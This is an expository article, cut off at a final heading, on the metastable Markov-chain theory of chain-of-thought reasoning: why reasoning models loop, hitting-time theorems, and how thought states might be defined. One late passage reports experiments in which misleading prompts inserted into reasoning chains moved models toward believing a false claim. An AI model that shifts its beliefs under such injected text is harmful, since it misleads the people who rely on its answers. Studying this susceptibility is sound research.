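# Metastable dynamics of chain-of-thought reasoning

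## Why long reasoning gets stuck: the idea and its background

The metastable account of chain-of-thought reasoning is a mathematical theory of how a language model moves through a long argument. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. On a hard problem, this text often stays among similar thoughts for a long time, then suddenly moves to a new idea. The theory treats this as a random process that moves quickly among closely related thoughts and only rarely jumps to different ones.

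Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the real solutions x of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A solver can go on expanding and collecting terms for pages, making only correct steps, without getting closer to an answer. The familiar quadratic formula is enough to solve the problem once the solver notices that the equation is quadratic in a. The formula gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. The second possibility contradicts the original equation when a is greater than 1. The first leaves a single real solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which is therefore the sum.

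The equation comes from a real trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prints part of an attempt to solve it by an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model squared both sides, rearranged the terms and reached the fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", wrote of an "aha moment", went back to the start and squared both sides again. The second attempt begins with the same manipulations as the first, though the paper reasonably presents the passage as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

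In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues modeled this pattern mathematically. They give algebraic manipulation as an example of an easy step and applying a relevant theorem as an example of a hard one. They first circulated the paper in February 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### How a model learns to reason at length

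Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each draw depends on all the text so far, so later steps can use any intermediate result the model has written. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature increases the chance of picking less likely ones.

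Pretraining sets the initial probabilities. The developer runs the model over a vast amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in the text. The result is called the base model. A step that people rarely take in writing tends to stay rare in its output.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed ones less probable. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero this way directly from a base model, with 16 attempts per question, each scored against the average of its group. The reward depended on the final answer and a required format, not on the quality of the steps in between. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school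 students, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

Distillation passes such abilities to a smaller "student" model by training it on text that a larger "teacher" model wrote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. DeepSeek found that these students did better than the small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning.

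The AIME figures above are pass@1 scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If attempts at a problem succeed independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, a hundred attempts have about an 87% chance of including a correct one. Pass@1 therefore reflects how often a model solves a problem, while pass@k at large k is closer to a measure of whether it can solve the problem at all. Training that makes a rare but available step common can raise pass@1 a great deal while hardly changing pass@k at large k.

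By late 2026, a chain of thought could be extremely long. Results in OpenAI's October release took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly converted this to 1 to 20 million tokens. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The model received roughly 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them.

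### Getting stuck in practice

DeepSeek-R1 often checks an assumption, finds it sound, and checks it again some paragraphs later, sometimes in a new formulation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) calls this *rumination*. It increases with problem difficulty, whether measured by repeated phrases or by vocabulary variety.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, followed a more severe case step by step. The problem, from the 2025 AIME, is to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order, sort the words, and find the probability that the last one contains G. A distilled student with 1.5 billion parameters, running at temperature zero, counted the possible pairings correctly. It then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair, and ended by repeating one statement without stopping. Pipis and colleagues cut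 the text just before this final loop and gave it to the student's 32-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher, also at temperature zero, made substantial progress. So the text could be continued productively from that point, but the student gave such a continuation too little probability.

Their explanation is that useful steps are often hard to learn, while restating a known fact is easy. Suppose that in the teacher's text the right next step has probability 0.7 and a restatement has 0.3, but the student cannot distinguish the right step from nine others that fit other contexts equally well. Training for likelihood makes the student spread the 0.7 evenly over all ten. The right step then has probability 0.07 and the restatement still has 0.3, so at temperature zero the student restates every time.

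About 30% of this student's responses to two years of AIME problems looped at temperature zero, compared with 4% of the teacher's. A response counted as looping if some run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the student's chains stayed longer than the teacher's. Randomness eventually gets the model out, but slowly.

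### Markov chains

To analyse staying and leaving in general, Kim and colleagues use a Markov chain, a process that moves step by step among states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and not on how the process got there or how long it has been there. Suppose a solver has two approaches to a problem, A and B. From A, the next step stays in A with probability 0.99 and moves to B with probability 0.01. From B, it stays with probability 0.96 and returns to A with probability 0.04. These four numbers make up the transition kernel, the table that gives the probability of each possible next state from each current state.

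The stationary distribution gives the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run. Here it is 80% for A and 20% for B, because at those shares moves from A to B are as frequent as moves from B to A (0.8 × 0.01 = 0.2 × 0.04).

The mixing time measures how long the starting point matters. It is the number of steps after which the probabilities of being in each state are within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution, wherever the process started. In the example, the mixing time is 86 steps for a distance of one percentage point.

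The hitting time is the number of steps until the process first reaches a given state. The hitting time of B from A averages 1/0.01, or 100 steps, but varies widely. About 37% of runs are still in A after 100 steps, and about 5% after 300. A run that has already spent 300 steps in A will still take another 100 on average, because the chance of leaving at each step doesn't depend on how long the run has been there.

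Each state in the theory is a thought state, a single unit of reasoning such as an assertion or an expression, which is much smaller than a whole approach. The hitting time is the number of reasoning steps before the chain of thought first reaches its conclusion. The absence of memory is a simplification, because a real language model draws on all its earlier text. Kim and colleagues justify it by imagining a model whose context holds only the previous state.

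### Metastability, from water to arguments

A metastable state lasts a long time but not forever. For example, if a ball sits in the shallower of two wells and gets small random pushes, almost every push leaves it near the bottom. Very rarely, a run of pushes in the same direction carries it over the ridge, and it soon reaches the deeper well. Supercooled water behaves similarly. Clean water a few degrees below its freezing point can stay liquid for a long time because the small crystal that ice needs to grow from seldom forms by chance, but the water freezes quickly once one does.

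Mathematicians have applied the idea to Markov chains. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* loosely describes chains whose states fall into groups, where moving between groups typically takes far longer than settling down within one. In *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*, Bianchi and Gaudillière (2011) proved that under simple conditions the distribution of the exit time approaches an exponential, which gives the same memoryless waiting as in the two-state example.

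This separation of timescales is the part of the physical picture that applies to reasoning. The point where the process entered a group of thoughts soon stops affecting its later steps. Exits from the group are rare, and the time already spent there doesn't help predict how much longer the process will stay.

The comparison with the ball does not extend to energy. The ball ends up in the deeper well because that well is lower, but nothing similar pulls a chain of thought towards the truth. The chain can leave one mistaken approach for another, or return to the one it just left. Kim and colleagues mention energy barriers when they describe metastability in general, but their own model contains only transition probabilities. They also do not assume reversibility, a common property of physical models in which every move is, in the long run, as frequent as its reverse, and which they consider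 unrealistic for language.

Some loops in real models don't fit the picture well. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Among the reasoning models, the share of looping responses ranged from about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 62% for a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Loops of whole statements usually followed an impasse. The model first repeated the same ideas in varying words, and only later repeated itself word for word.

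Up to that point, a metastable process could produce much the same behaviour. After it, the repetition reinforced itself. The model's attention stayed on the recent repetitions, its uncertainty about the next token fell towards zero, and Duan and colleagues describe the resulting cycle as inescapable. A metastable chain that has settled into a group of states is about as likely to leave at the thousandth step as at the hundredth, whereas each round of these loops makes the next one more certain. If the theory describes real models, it describes the circling that comes before the self-reinforcing loop.

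### What the theory claims

The theory treats thought states and the possible steps between them as a reasoning graph. Easy steps join states with roughly the same meaning into clusters, within which the process mixes quickly. Hard steps are the rare links between clusters. In the opening equation, all the expanded and rearranged versions belong to one cluster, and solving for *a* is a link out of it. Some links connect much more distant ideas. For example, OpenAI reported that an internal model had used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the chain of thought, which doesn't show how long the model worked before it turned to those tools.

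Kim and colleagues make three claims about such a graph. One is that reasoning rarely leaves a cluster, so the time to reach an answer depends mainly on how many hard steps the problem needs and how unlikely each one is.

Search can also find the steps that lead out of the states where the model gets stuck. It runs the base model many times from the same starting point, notes which states the model keeps visiting, and records the steps by which it finally leaves them. This doesn't require checking any answers, because the search uses an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the model's own behaviour, here the rarity of the step.

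The remaining claim is that the recorded steps can be used for training. Reinforcement learning can make them more probable in the base model, so that later chains of thought leave each cluster sooner. Alternatively, distillation can train a smaller model on only the moves between clusters, leaving out the steps within them.

The training that made reasoning models successful used a different reward from the one in this account. DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers, while the search of Kim and colleagues rewards leaving a cluster, whether or not the new cluster lies on the way to the solution. Kim and colleagues suggest outcome rewards, which depend on the correctness of the final answer, as a direction for future work.

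Kim and colleagues prove theorems about what they call a toy model, and they report no experiments on a language model. Their "pretrained model" is a table with one adjustable number for each pair of states, trained on examples of single steps. The results about that table hold under the paper's assumptions. The proofs assume that chains of thought fall into clusters with rare exits, and whether this is true of real models is an empirical question.

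## Metastability: dense clusters and rare exits

Kim and colleagues build their model by taking a process with no hard steps and allowing a few. A small number ε ≥ 0 sets how likely those steps are. For each ε, there is a Markov chain on the same finite set of thought states with transition kernel p^ε, where p^ε(y|x) is the probability that the next state is y when the current state is x. As ε shrinks to 0, these probabilities approach those of p^0.

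At ε = 0, the states split into K separate clusters, C₁ to C_K. Within a cluster, the chain can get from any state to any other, but it can never leave the cluster. For any ε > 0, it can get from every state to every other. M is the number of states in the largest cluster. The smallest cluster must be comparable in size, and K must not grow faster than some fixed power of M.

A ring of four clusters with ten states each (K = 4, M = 10) illustrates this. Each cluster has one exit state. From any of the other nine, the chain moves to one of the cluster's ten states with equal probability, including the one it is already in. From the exit state, the chain takes a link to the next cluster with probability ε, and otherwise moves within its cluster by the same rule as the other states. The link always leads to the same non-exit state of the next cluster. Links run one way, from cluster 1 to 2,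 3, 4 and back to 1. The problem starts in cluster 1 and the answer is a state in cluster 4, three hard steps away.

For the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x from the previous section, the exit state could be a² − (2x² + 1)a + x⁴ − x = 0, which groups the terms by powers of a. A solver can write this equation many times before noticing that it is quadratic in a.

### Four assumptions

Assumption 1 is that the clusters are dense, which means that the chain mixes quickly inside each one. Because the chain sometimes leaves a cluster, Kim and colleagues state this using a construction from Carl Meyer's 1989 paper on nearly reducible systems. The construction records the chain only while it is in the cluster and deletes everything between an exit and the next return. The result is a Markov chain on that cluster alone, which Meyer called the stochastic complement.

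How fast this chain mixes depends on the eigenvalues of its kernel. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution. Each of the others is the factor by which one pattern of departure from that distribution changes at every step. The spectral gap is 1 minus the size of the next largest eigenvalue, so with a gap of 0.2 even the most persistent pattern loses a fifth of its size per step. This gap measures mixing when the chain is reversible. For other chains, Kim and colleagues use the *pseudo-spectral gap*. They combine m steps of the chain with m steps of the same chain run backwards in time, take the ordinary gap of the result, and divide by m. The pseudo-spectral gap is the largest value that any m gives.

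Assumption 1 requires this gap to stay above a fixed positive number γ however large the clusters are, so the mixing time grows no faster than the logarithm of M. The assumption also requires the stationary distribution inside a cluster to be nearly uniform, with each state's share of the time of order 1/M. "Of order" means between two fixed positive multiples of the quantity, however large M and K become. For reasoning, this means that the model can get from any version of a thought to any equivalent version in a few easy steps, and no version takes up most of its time.

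Assumption 2 says that every cluster has at least one hard step, or sparse edge, leading out of it. The number of exit states per cluster and the number of sparse edges from each exit state are bounded, and at most one sparse edge joins any two clusters. Each sparse edge has a probability proportional to ε, and the easy steps from the same exit state become slightly less likely to make room for it. New ideas are therefore few, come only from a few particular formulations, and are all about equally hard to have.

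The task is to get from an input state X_in to an output state X_out. Under Assumption 3, the easiest route takes on the order of K hard steps, on average over the tasks. This is a strong requirement, because if each cluster had two exits and the links branched like a family tree, ten hard steps could reach any of about a thousand clusters. Needing on the order of K steps instead suggests long arguments in which the ideas have to come largely in a fixed order, as in the ring.

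Assumption 4 is that no cluster is much harder to reach than the others. Kim and colleagues state it for the meta-chain, whose states are whole clusters. Roughly, a chain that starts at some state must visit any given other cluster before returning to that state with probability at least of order ε. This holds in the ring because a chain that leaves a cluster must pass through all the others before returning.

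### The criterion for metastability

Whether a chain is metastable depends on how easily it moves between a few representative states. Let R be a set of states. The members of R are metastable points if the following ratio tends to 0 along with ε, for every x in R and every y outside it:

P(from x, reach another point of R before returning to x) ÷ P(from y, reach R before returning to y)

In words, getting to one of the representatives from elsewhere is much easier than getting from one representative to another.

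In the ring, let R contain one ordinary state from each cluster. A chain that starts at any other state has a probability of about one half of reaching its cluster's representative before it returns to where it started. A chain that starts at a representative has a probability of about ε of reaching another cluster before it returns. The ratio of the second probability to the first is therefore about 0.002 when ε is 0.001 and about 0.02 when ε is 0.01, and it goes to 0 with ε. If R had a fifth point, the ratio would not go to 0, because two points would share a cluster and the chain would get from one to the other half the time. *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains* (Betz and Le Roux, 2014) shows that, in general, one point from each cluster makes a metastable set and no further point can be added.

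The definition goes back to *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains* (2002), by Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues. They proved that each metastable point has its own eigenvalue very close to 1, and that the distance from 1 is the inverse of the mean exit time. They also showed that the exit times are almost exactly exponentially distributed.

These theorems don't directly cover the reasoning model. They require a reversible chain and exit times that differ in order of magnitude between metastable points, whereas here all the clusters have exit times of the same order. Kim and colleagues therefore adopt the definition but derive their times using the methods of Betz and Le Roux, which don't need reversibility. Betz and Le Roux let ε go to 0 on a fixed set of states, while Kim and colleagues let the clusters grow and track the errors.

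Several fields arrived at such chains separately. Betz and Le Roux mention chemists studying reaction rates, computer scientists ranking web pages and economists studying repeated games, and found that these groups rarely cited one another. Tifenbach calls the chains *nearly uncoupled* in a thesis on algorithms for analysing them.

### Traps, slow mixing and local optima

An absorbing trap is a set of states that the chain can enter but never leave. A metastable cluster looks much the same over a short run, but the chain eventually leaves it. With ε = 0.001, about 90% of runs that start in cluster 1 of the ring are still there after 1,000 steps, compared with 100% for an absorbing trap. Kim and colleagues rule out absorbing traps by assuming that every state can be reached from every other when ε is positive. The self-reinforcing loops that Duan and colleagues observed are closer to traps.

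Metastable chains approach their overall stationary distribution slowly, but so do many chains that are not metastable. Milias-Argeitis and Lygeros, in *Efficient stochastic simulation of metastable Markov chains*, distinguish metastable chains by the presence of two or more "pseudo-equilibrium" states, in which the process seems to have settled.

The ring of clusters differs from a plain circle of 40 states in which the chain stays put, moves left or moves right with probability one third each. The chain on the circle takes about 500 steps to get within one percentage point of its stationary distribution, but it does not settle in any region along the way. Its leading eigenvalues are 1, 0.992, 0.967 and 0.927, with each of the last three occurring twice, and the rest continue to fall gradually. In the ring of clusters with ε = 0.001, four eigenvalues lie within about 0.0002 of 1 and the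 other 36 lie within about 0.001 of 0. This wide gap between the two groups is characteristic of metastability.

A model that works steadily through a 500-line calculation in a long chain of thought is slow in the same way as the plain circle. No single rare step delays it, so making rare steps more likely would not help it much.

A local optimum is a point that is better than all its neighbours by some measure. Local optima and metastable points overlap in the random walks on a landscape that Bovier and colleagues discuss. There, the natural metastable points are the local minima, and the time to get from one to another grows exponentially with the height of the pass between them. Shallow minima don't count, because the walk leaves them too quickly. The reasoning model has no landscape, and in the long run its walk spends a quarter of the time in each of the ring's four clusters.

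### How long it takes to reach an answer

Under the four assumptions, the expected hitting time of X_out, averaged over tasks, is of order KM/ε, apart from factors of log M. This is the main result about times, and it holds for every ε up to a limit of order 1/(M(log M)⁴).

Once the chain has been in a cluster for longer than the mixing time, its position approximately follows the cluster's stationary distribution. It is then in an exit state with probability of order 1/M, and from there it takes a link out of the cluster with probability of order ε. The chance of leaving is therefore of order ε/M per step, and the mean dwell time is of order M/ε.

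This is not yet a proof, because successive steps are not independent. A chain that is far from the exit now may well be far from it at the next step too. Kim and colleagues therefore check the chain only once per mixing time. Between checks it has time to spread out over the cluster, so at each check it is in an exit state with probability at least of order 1/M, whatever happened before. Ignoring the steps in between can only make the estimated dwell time too long. Since the mixing time is of order log M, this gives an upper bound of order (M log M)/ε. A separate argument gives a lower bound of order M/ε. The logarithmic gap between the two bounds is one of those that the theorem leaves open.

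A task that needs N hard steps takes at least N dwell times. By Assumption 3, the average N is of order K, so the expected hitting time is at least of order KM/ε.

For the upper bound, Kim and colleagues must rule out that the chain needs many more exits than the minimum, for example because it repeatedly goes back. They use an exact formula for round trips from Betz and Le Roux. Let π be the long-run share of time that the chain spends at X_in, so that it returns to X_in every 1/π steps on average. Let q be the chance that it visits X_out between one return and the next. The mean time to go from X_in to X_out and back is 1/(πq). There are about KM states with similar shares, so π is of order 1/(KM), and q is at least of order ε by Assumption 4. The round trip therefore takes at most on the order of KM/ε steps on average, and the one-way trip takes less.

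In the ring with ε = 0.001, π is 1/40 and q is about 0.001. The round trip takes 40/0.001 = 40,000 steps, which is four dwell times of 10,000 steps each.

The limit on ε is needed because the argument assumes that the chain mixes within a cluster before leaving it. Suppose the ring's links arrived directly at the exit states. With ε = 0.001, the mean dwell time would be 9,991 steps, compared with 10,000 from a random starting state, so the point of arrival would hardly matter. With ε = 0.5, it would be 11 steps, compared with 20. The chain would often leave again at once, and M/ε would no longer describe its behaviour.

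The precise form of the limit on ε comes from the proof, which compares the chain with a version that has no hard steps. The comparison runs for somewhat more than M log M steps, long enough to visit any chosen state of a cluster. The two chains can diverge by an amount of order ε at each step, and later steps of the proof multiply the accumulated error by (log M)². The result still vanishes as M grows if the limit on ε has four factors of log M, but not if it has only three.

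The theorem leaves the constant in this limit unspecified, so it doesn't determine whether ε = 0.01 is small enough for clusters of ten states. For the ring, the exit probability can be calculated directly. A chain in a cluster is at the exit state a tenth of the time, so with ε = 0.001 it leaves with probability 0.0001 per step. The chance that it is still in the cluster after 1,000 steps is 0.9999^1000, or 90.5%.

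| | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean dwell time in one cluster | 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Chance of leaving within 1,000 steps | 9.5% | 63% |
| Mean time for three exits | 30,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
| Chance of three exits within 10,000 steps | 8% | 99.7% |

In both cases, reaching the answer takes about 40 further steps on average. Finding the right state in cluster 4 takes 10, and the other 30 come from the few runs that leave the cluster before finding it and have to go around the whole ring again.

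The last row of the table matters most for a model with a limited budget. Making hard steps ten times as likely cuts the mean time to a tenth and raises the share of runs that reach cluster 4 within 10,000 steps from about one in twelve to nearly all.

M affects the result only through the share of time the chain spends at the exit. If the chain spent a thousandth of its time at the ring's exit states instead of a tenth, the mean dwell time at ε = 0.001 would be a million steps, even though the clusters would be no larger. Assumption 1 excludes this by requiring all shares to be similar. Real cases could violate this assumption, such as when the model hardly ever writes down a useful formulation.

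Betz and Le Roux proved that if each transition probability changes only by a factor that approaches 1 as ε goes to 0, the chance of reaching one set of states before another also changes only by such a factor. They call this rather surprising, because the number of steps can grow without limit and the errors might have added up. But the errors must be small relative to each probability. Mistaking an exit probability of 0.001 for 0.002 is an error of only 0.1 percentage points, but it halves the estimated dwell time.

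### Hard cases

Some steps inside a cluster are as improbable as the links between clusters without being hard. If the chain moves within a cluster of 1,000 states as it does within the clusters of the ring, every ordinary step has a probability of about 0.001, as low as that of a link at ε = 0.001. Deleting one of these steps would change almost nothing, because the chain has many other ways to make the same move, but deleting a link would break the ring, because the chain has no other way to the next cluster. If an improbable step is the only way into some part of a cluster, the chain no longer mixes quickly there, and that part has to count as a separate cluster. Kim and colleagues point out that there may be many improbable steps inside clusters, so making every improbable step more likely is not the way to speed up reasoning.

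Errors are harder to account for in this model. Kim and colleagues call a path valid when the kernel gives each of its steps a positive probability, whether or not the steps are logically correct. A sign error that leads to a new cluster of thoughts therefore counts as a hard step, just as a good idea does.

Suppose each of the first three clusters of the ring has a second exit state, with a link of the same probability to a cluster of mistaken thoughts. One link of that probability leads back. At ε = 0.001 the chain leaves each of the three clusters after 5,000 steps on average, but half the time it enters the mistaken cluster and takes another 10,000 steps on average to return. Getting from one cluster to the next therefore takes an average of 20,000 steps instead of 10,000. If training made both exits ten times as likely but didn't change the link back, the average would fall only to 11,000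 steps.

The theorem still holds in such a case because the chain can always recover. A real model may instead finish its mistaken argument and give a wrong answer. If every error in the example ended the attempt, only one run in eight would reach cluster 4, whatever the value of ε. Making all the exits more likely would then produce both right and wrong answers sooner, without improving accuracy. This seems to be the most serious limitation of the theorem as an account of problem solving, since it covers how long a chain takes to reach the answer but not where else the chain might stop.

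Clusters can also lie inside larger clusters. In a proof, rewritings of one formula plausibly sit inside a lemma, and several lemmas inside one method. Suppose links of probability 0.001 join clusters 1 and 2 in both directions, and likewise 3 and 4. The only link from the first pair to the second starts in cluster 2 and has a probability of one in a million. The chain then moves between clusters 1 and 2 about once every 10,000 steps, but it leaves the pair only about once every 20 million steps. The formula KM/ε with ε = 0.001 would give 40,000 steps.

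Assumption 4 excludes this arrangement. Kim and colleagues note that where the assumption fails, one can apply the same analysis again to the chain of clusters. Betz and Le Roux do this by replacing each cluster with a single state, speeding up time until the most likely move between clusters is no longer rare, looking for clusters among the new states, and repeating. Their examples show that one can't ignore the rarest links, because a link that has no effect on one timescale may be the only route between clusters on the next, and leaving it out would make part of the graph unreachable.

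Assumption 4 fails more mildly when the chain can go back to earlier clusters. If the ring is cut between clusters 4 and 1, and neighbouring clusters are linked in both directions, each link with its own exit state, the chain often returns to a cluster it has just left. At ε = 0.001, this doubles the mean time from cluster 1 to cluster 4 to about 60,000 steps. With K clusters in a line, the mean time from the first to the last grows with K² instead of K.

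Finally, the task assumes a known target. For a proof, Kim and colleagues suggest that X_out could be the symbol QED. But a model can write QED after any line. If writing it were an easy step from every state, the task would need no hard steps and Assumption 3 would fail. The target would have to be something like QED at the end of a correct proof, which can't be identified from the wording alone.

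The chain's movements do not depend on the target, so the hitting time is the time of the first visit to the answer, even if nothing marks it as the answer. In the ring, if the answer goes unrecognised, the run stays in cluster 4 for about another 10,000 steps at ε = 0.001 and then moves on. At an arbitrary late moment, such a run is in cluster 4 with probability 1/4 and at the answer with probability 1/40. For problems whose answer the model has to compute, Kim and colleagues add a separate task in which the answer depends on the hard steps along the path.

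## What counts as a thought state in a real model

The hitting-time theorem assumes a process without memory. But a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, computes each new token from everything in its context, including the problem and any approach the model has tried and abandoned.

When DeepSeek-R1-Zero squared both sides of its equation for the second time, for example, the context also contained a failed attempt, which could have changed what came next. In the ring of clusters, such memory would make the chance of taking a link depend on what the run had already done. This could help if a record of failure makes a new idea more likely, but it could also lead to self-reinforcing loops like those Duan and colleagues observed.

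Taking the whole text so far as the state always restores the Markov property, but the text only grows, so the process never visits the same state twice. It therefore has no clusters to mix in and no stationary distribution. There are also too many states to study, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. A useful definition has to discard most of the history and keep whatever affects the next steps.

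### A state as a logical assertion

Kim and colleagues define a state as a single assertion and restrict the context to the previous one. Under this restriction, next-token prediction defines the probabilities of the next state, but ordinary reasoning models don't limit the context this way.

A model under this restriction has no access to the problem unless every state restates it, and it can't detect when it has returned to an earlier state. It also can't keep a running result, which is needed for the computation task that Kim and colleagues add to their theory. Each hard step in this task acts on a "logical value", for instance by switching it between true and false. Two paths to the same final assertion can therefore end with different values, and the assertion alone isn't enough to determine which is right. In their analysis, a separate component computes the value from the path.

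Another solution is to include the value in the state, but this enlarges the graph. Suppose that only the ring's link from cluster 4 back to cluster 1 switches the value. Each cluster then splits into a "true" copy and a "false" copy, with no easy steps between them. The ring now has eight clusters, and at ε = 0.001 a full lap takes 80,000 steps on average instead of 40,000.

*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) mentions methods that restrict the context, either by compressing a long chain of thought into a short state or by having the model reason in chunks and carry over a state of constant size. For these systems the Markov assumption is nearly true by design, but the natural state is a whole chunk of reasoning plus the carried text, which is much larger than one assertion.

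### A state as a set of histories with the same future

In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) leave the context unrestricted and group histories into states by what can follow them. Two histories belong to the same state if the model gives nearly the same probabilities to every possible continuation through the end of the text. The idea comes from Littman, Sutton and Singh's 2001 work on "predictive representations of state." If the probabilities match exactly, the states have the Markov property, because adding the same next token to both histories leaves their futures matching.

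"Nearly the same" needs a tolerance, and the choice matters for rare steps. In the ring, the nine ordinary states of a cluster have identical futures, because each leads to all ten states with equal probability. The exit state differs from them only by its link, so at ε = 0.001 the probabilities of its possible futures differ from theirs by at most 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the 40 states reduce to eight, an ordinary state and an exit state for each cluster. With a tolerance of 0.01, they reduce to four, one per cluster, and the distinction between exit states and ordinary states is lost.

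A tolerance alone also doesn't sort histories into separate groups, because history A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A is too far from C. Sorting them requires another rule, such as rounding the probabilities.

Hu and colleagues argue that a language model must have far fewer effective states than histories, because its capacity is finite:

1. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.
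2. For predicting what the model will do, only the future that a history leads to matters. The number of effective states is therefore the number of distinguishable futures.
3. A model with d parameters can encode at most on the order of e^d distinguishable distributions.
4. Long histories outnumber this limit, so a great many of them must share a future.

The third premise is doubtful. The number of parameters limits how many different models there can be, but it doesn't put the same limit on how many different outputs one model can give for different inputs. Even a small model that copies its context produces a different continuation for every context it can copy.

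The limit is also too high to force any compression at realistic lengths. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, e^d is about 10 to the power of 650 million. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, possible histories outnumber this only beyond about 130 million tokens. The chains behind OpenAI's October results were probably far shorter, and they surely came from a much larger model with a higher limit. Training may still teach a model to treat many histories alike, but whether it does is an empirical question.

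### The sliding-puzzle test

Nobody can currently list the predictive states of a real language model, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the idea on a sliding puzzle with two rows of three squares, holding five numbered tiles and a blank. One of the three moves shifts the blank between the two middle squares, and each of the other two cycles three tiles in one half of the board. These moves connect 120 positions.

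Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a randomly initialized one-layer transformer with about 14,000 parameters. The model received a start and a target position and had at most 12 moves to reach the target, which was four moves away in one experiment and six in another. It received a reward only for reaching the target. They used 500 pairs of positions for training and 200 for validation.

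A history is the pair and the moves so far. Each history has a tree of all its continuations, which leaves out moves with a probability below 0.05 and rounds the probabilities of the rest. Two histories count as the same state if their trees, including the rounded probabilities, are identical, even if the histories come from different pairs. The compression ratio is 1 minus the ratio of states to histories.

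The ratio started close to 100% because the untrained model chose moves almost at random and so treated all histories alike. It fell as the model learned to prefer different moves in different situations, then rose again and settled between 65% and 91%, or about three to 11 histories per state. An appendix gives a range of roughly 78% to 93% for the strictest rounding, which is hard to reconcile with the main figure because stricter rounding should give lower ratios.

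Much of this compression would occur in any good solver of such a small puzzle. If a model always played one fixed shortest solution for each pair, the 700 pairs at a distance of four would give 2,800 histories with moves still to make. Each history would be followed by one to four moves, and with three kinds of move there are at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 such sequences. The compression ratio would therefore be about 96% or more. The puzzle also suits the idea unusually well because the best next move depends only on the current position and the target, whereas the next step in a long proof may depend on earlier steps in many more ways.

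The threshold of 0.05 is the main limitation for the metastable account. It excludes a hard step with a probability of 0.001, so the measurement misses the transitions the theory is about. The test shows that a trained transformer can treat many histories as one state, but it can't show slow exits. In the trained model, many starting points lead into a few shared states, and from there the model follows almost a single route to the target, so these states don't resemble dense clusters either.

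### A state as a group of hidden representations

As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. Researchers can record these lists from real models, group similar ones and treat each group as a state. The last layer's list at the end of a sentence determines the probabilities of the next token, but it is not a complete state, because the model again uses what it stored for all the earlier text when it predicts the tokens after that.

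Finding several groups is not enough to show metastability. A process that picks one of two places by coin toss at every step has two clear modes, but it stays in each for only two steps on average.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the last layer's representation at the end of each sentence in eight models, which gave them about 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next. A single linear rule for predicting the next representation from the current one explained 51% of the variance (R² = 0.51), and its errors fell into several clusters.

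They therefore fitted a model with four regimes, each with its own linear rule, in which the regime changes from sentence to sentence as a Markov chain. The model works mainly in the 40 directions in which the representations vary most, which capture about half of the variance. On reasoning chains not used for fitting, R² rose to 0.68. Because the two models differ in more than the number of regimes, it is more informative to compare four regimes with one in the same 40 directions. Four regimes reached an R² of 0.74 and one regime reached 0.58.

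These results are good evidence for several modes, but they provide little evidence about slow exits. The regimes come from grouping the errors of the linear rule, so each one describes a way of moving from one sentence to the next, not a place where reasoning stays. The 40,000 transitions come from about 9,800 chains, and roughly four transitions per chain are too few to observe a long stay. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed small changes between sentences as noise, but a model moving around within a cluster might produce many such changes.

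They call the clumps metastable, by analogy with a particle in two wells, and work out the physics of the wells in an appendix. Neither the main text nor the appendices give the fitted transition probabilities or the dwell times for the four regimes. The models, which include Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, predate the long-reasoning models that the theory is meant to explain.

One of their experiments comes closer to showing persistence. They inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 sentences and repeatedly measured how strongly the model believed a false claim. Most chains either stayed close to disbelief or moved sharply to belief. A version with three regimes predicted the final belief with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. But the prompts pushed the model from one belief to the other, whereas a metastable process leaves a cluster through its own rare steps.

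### Do the groups show ideas or positions?

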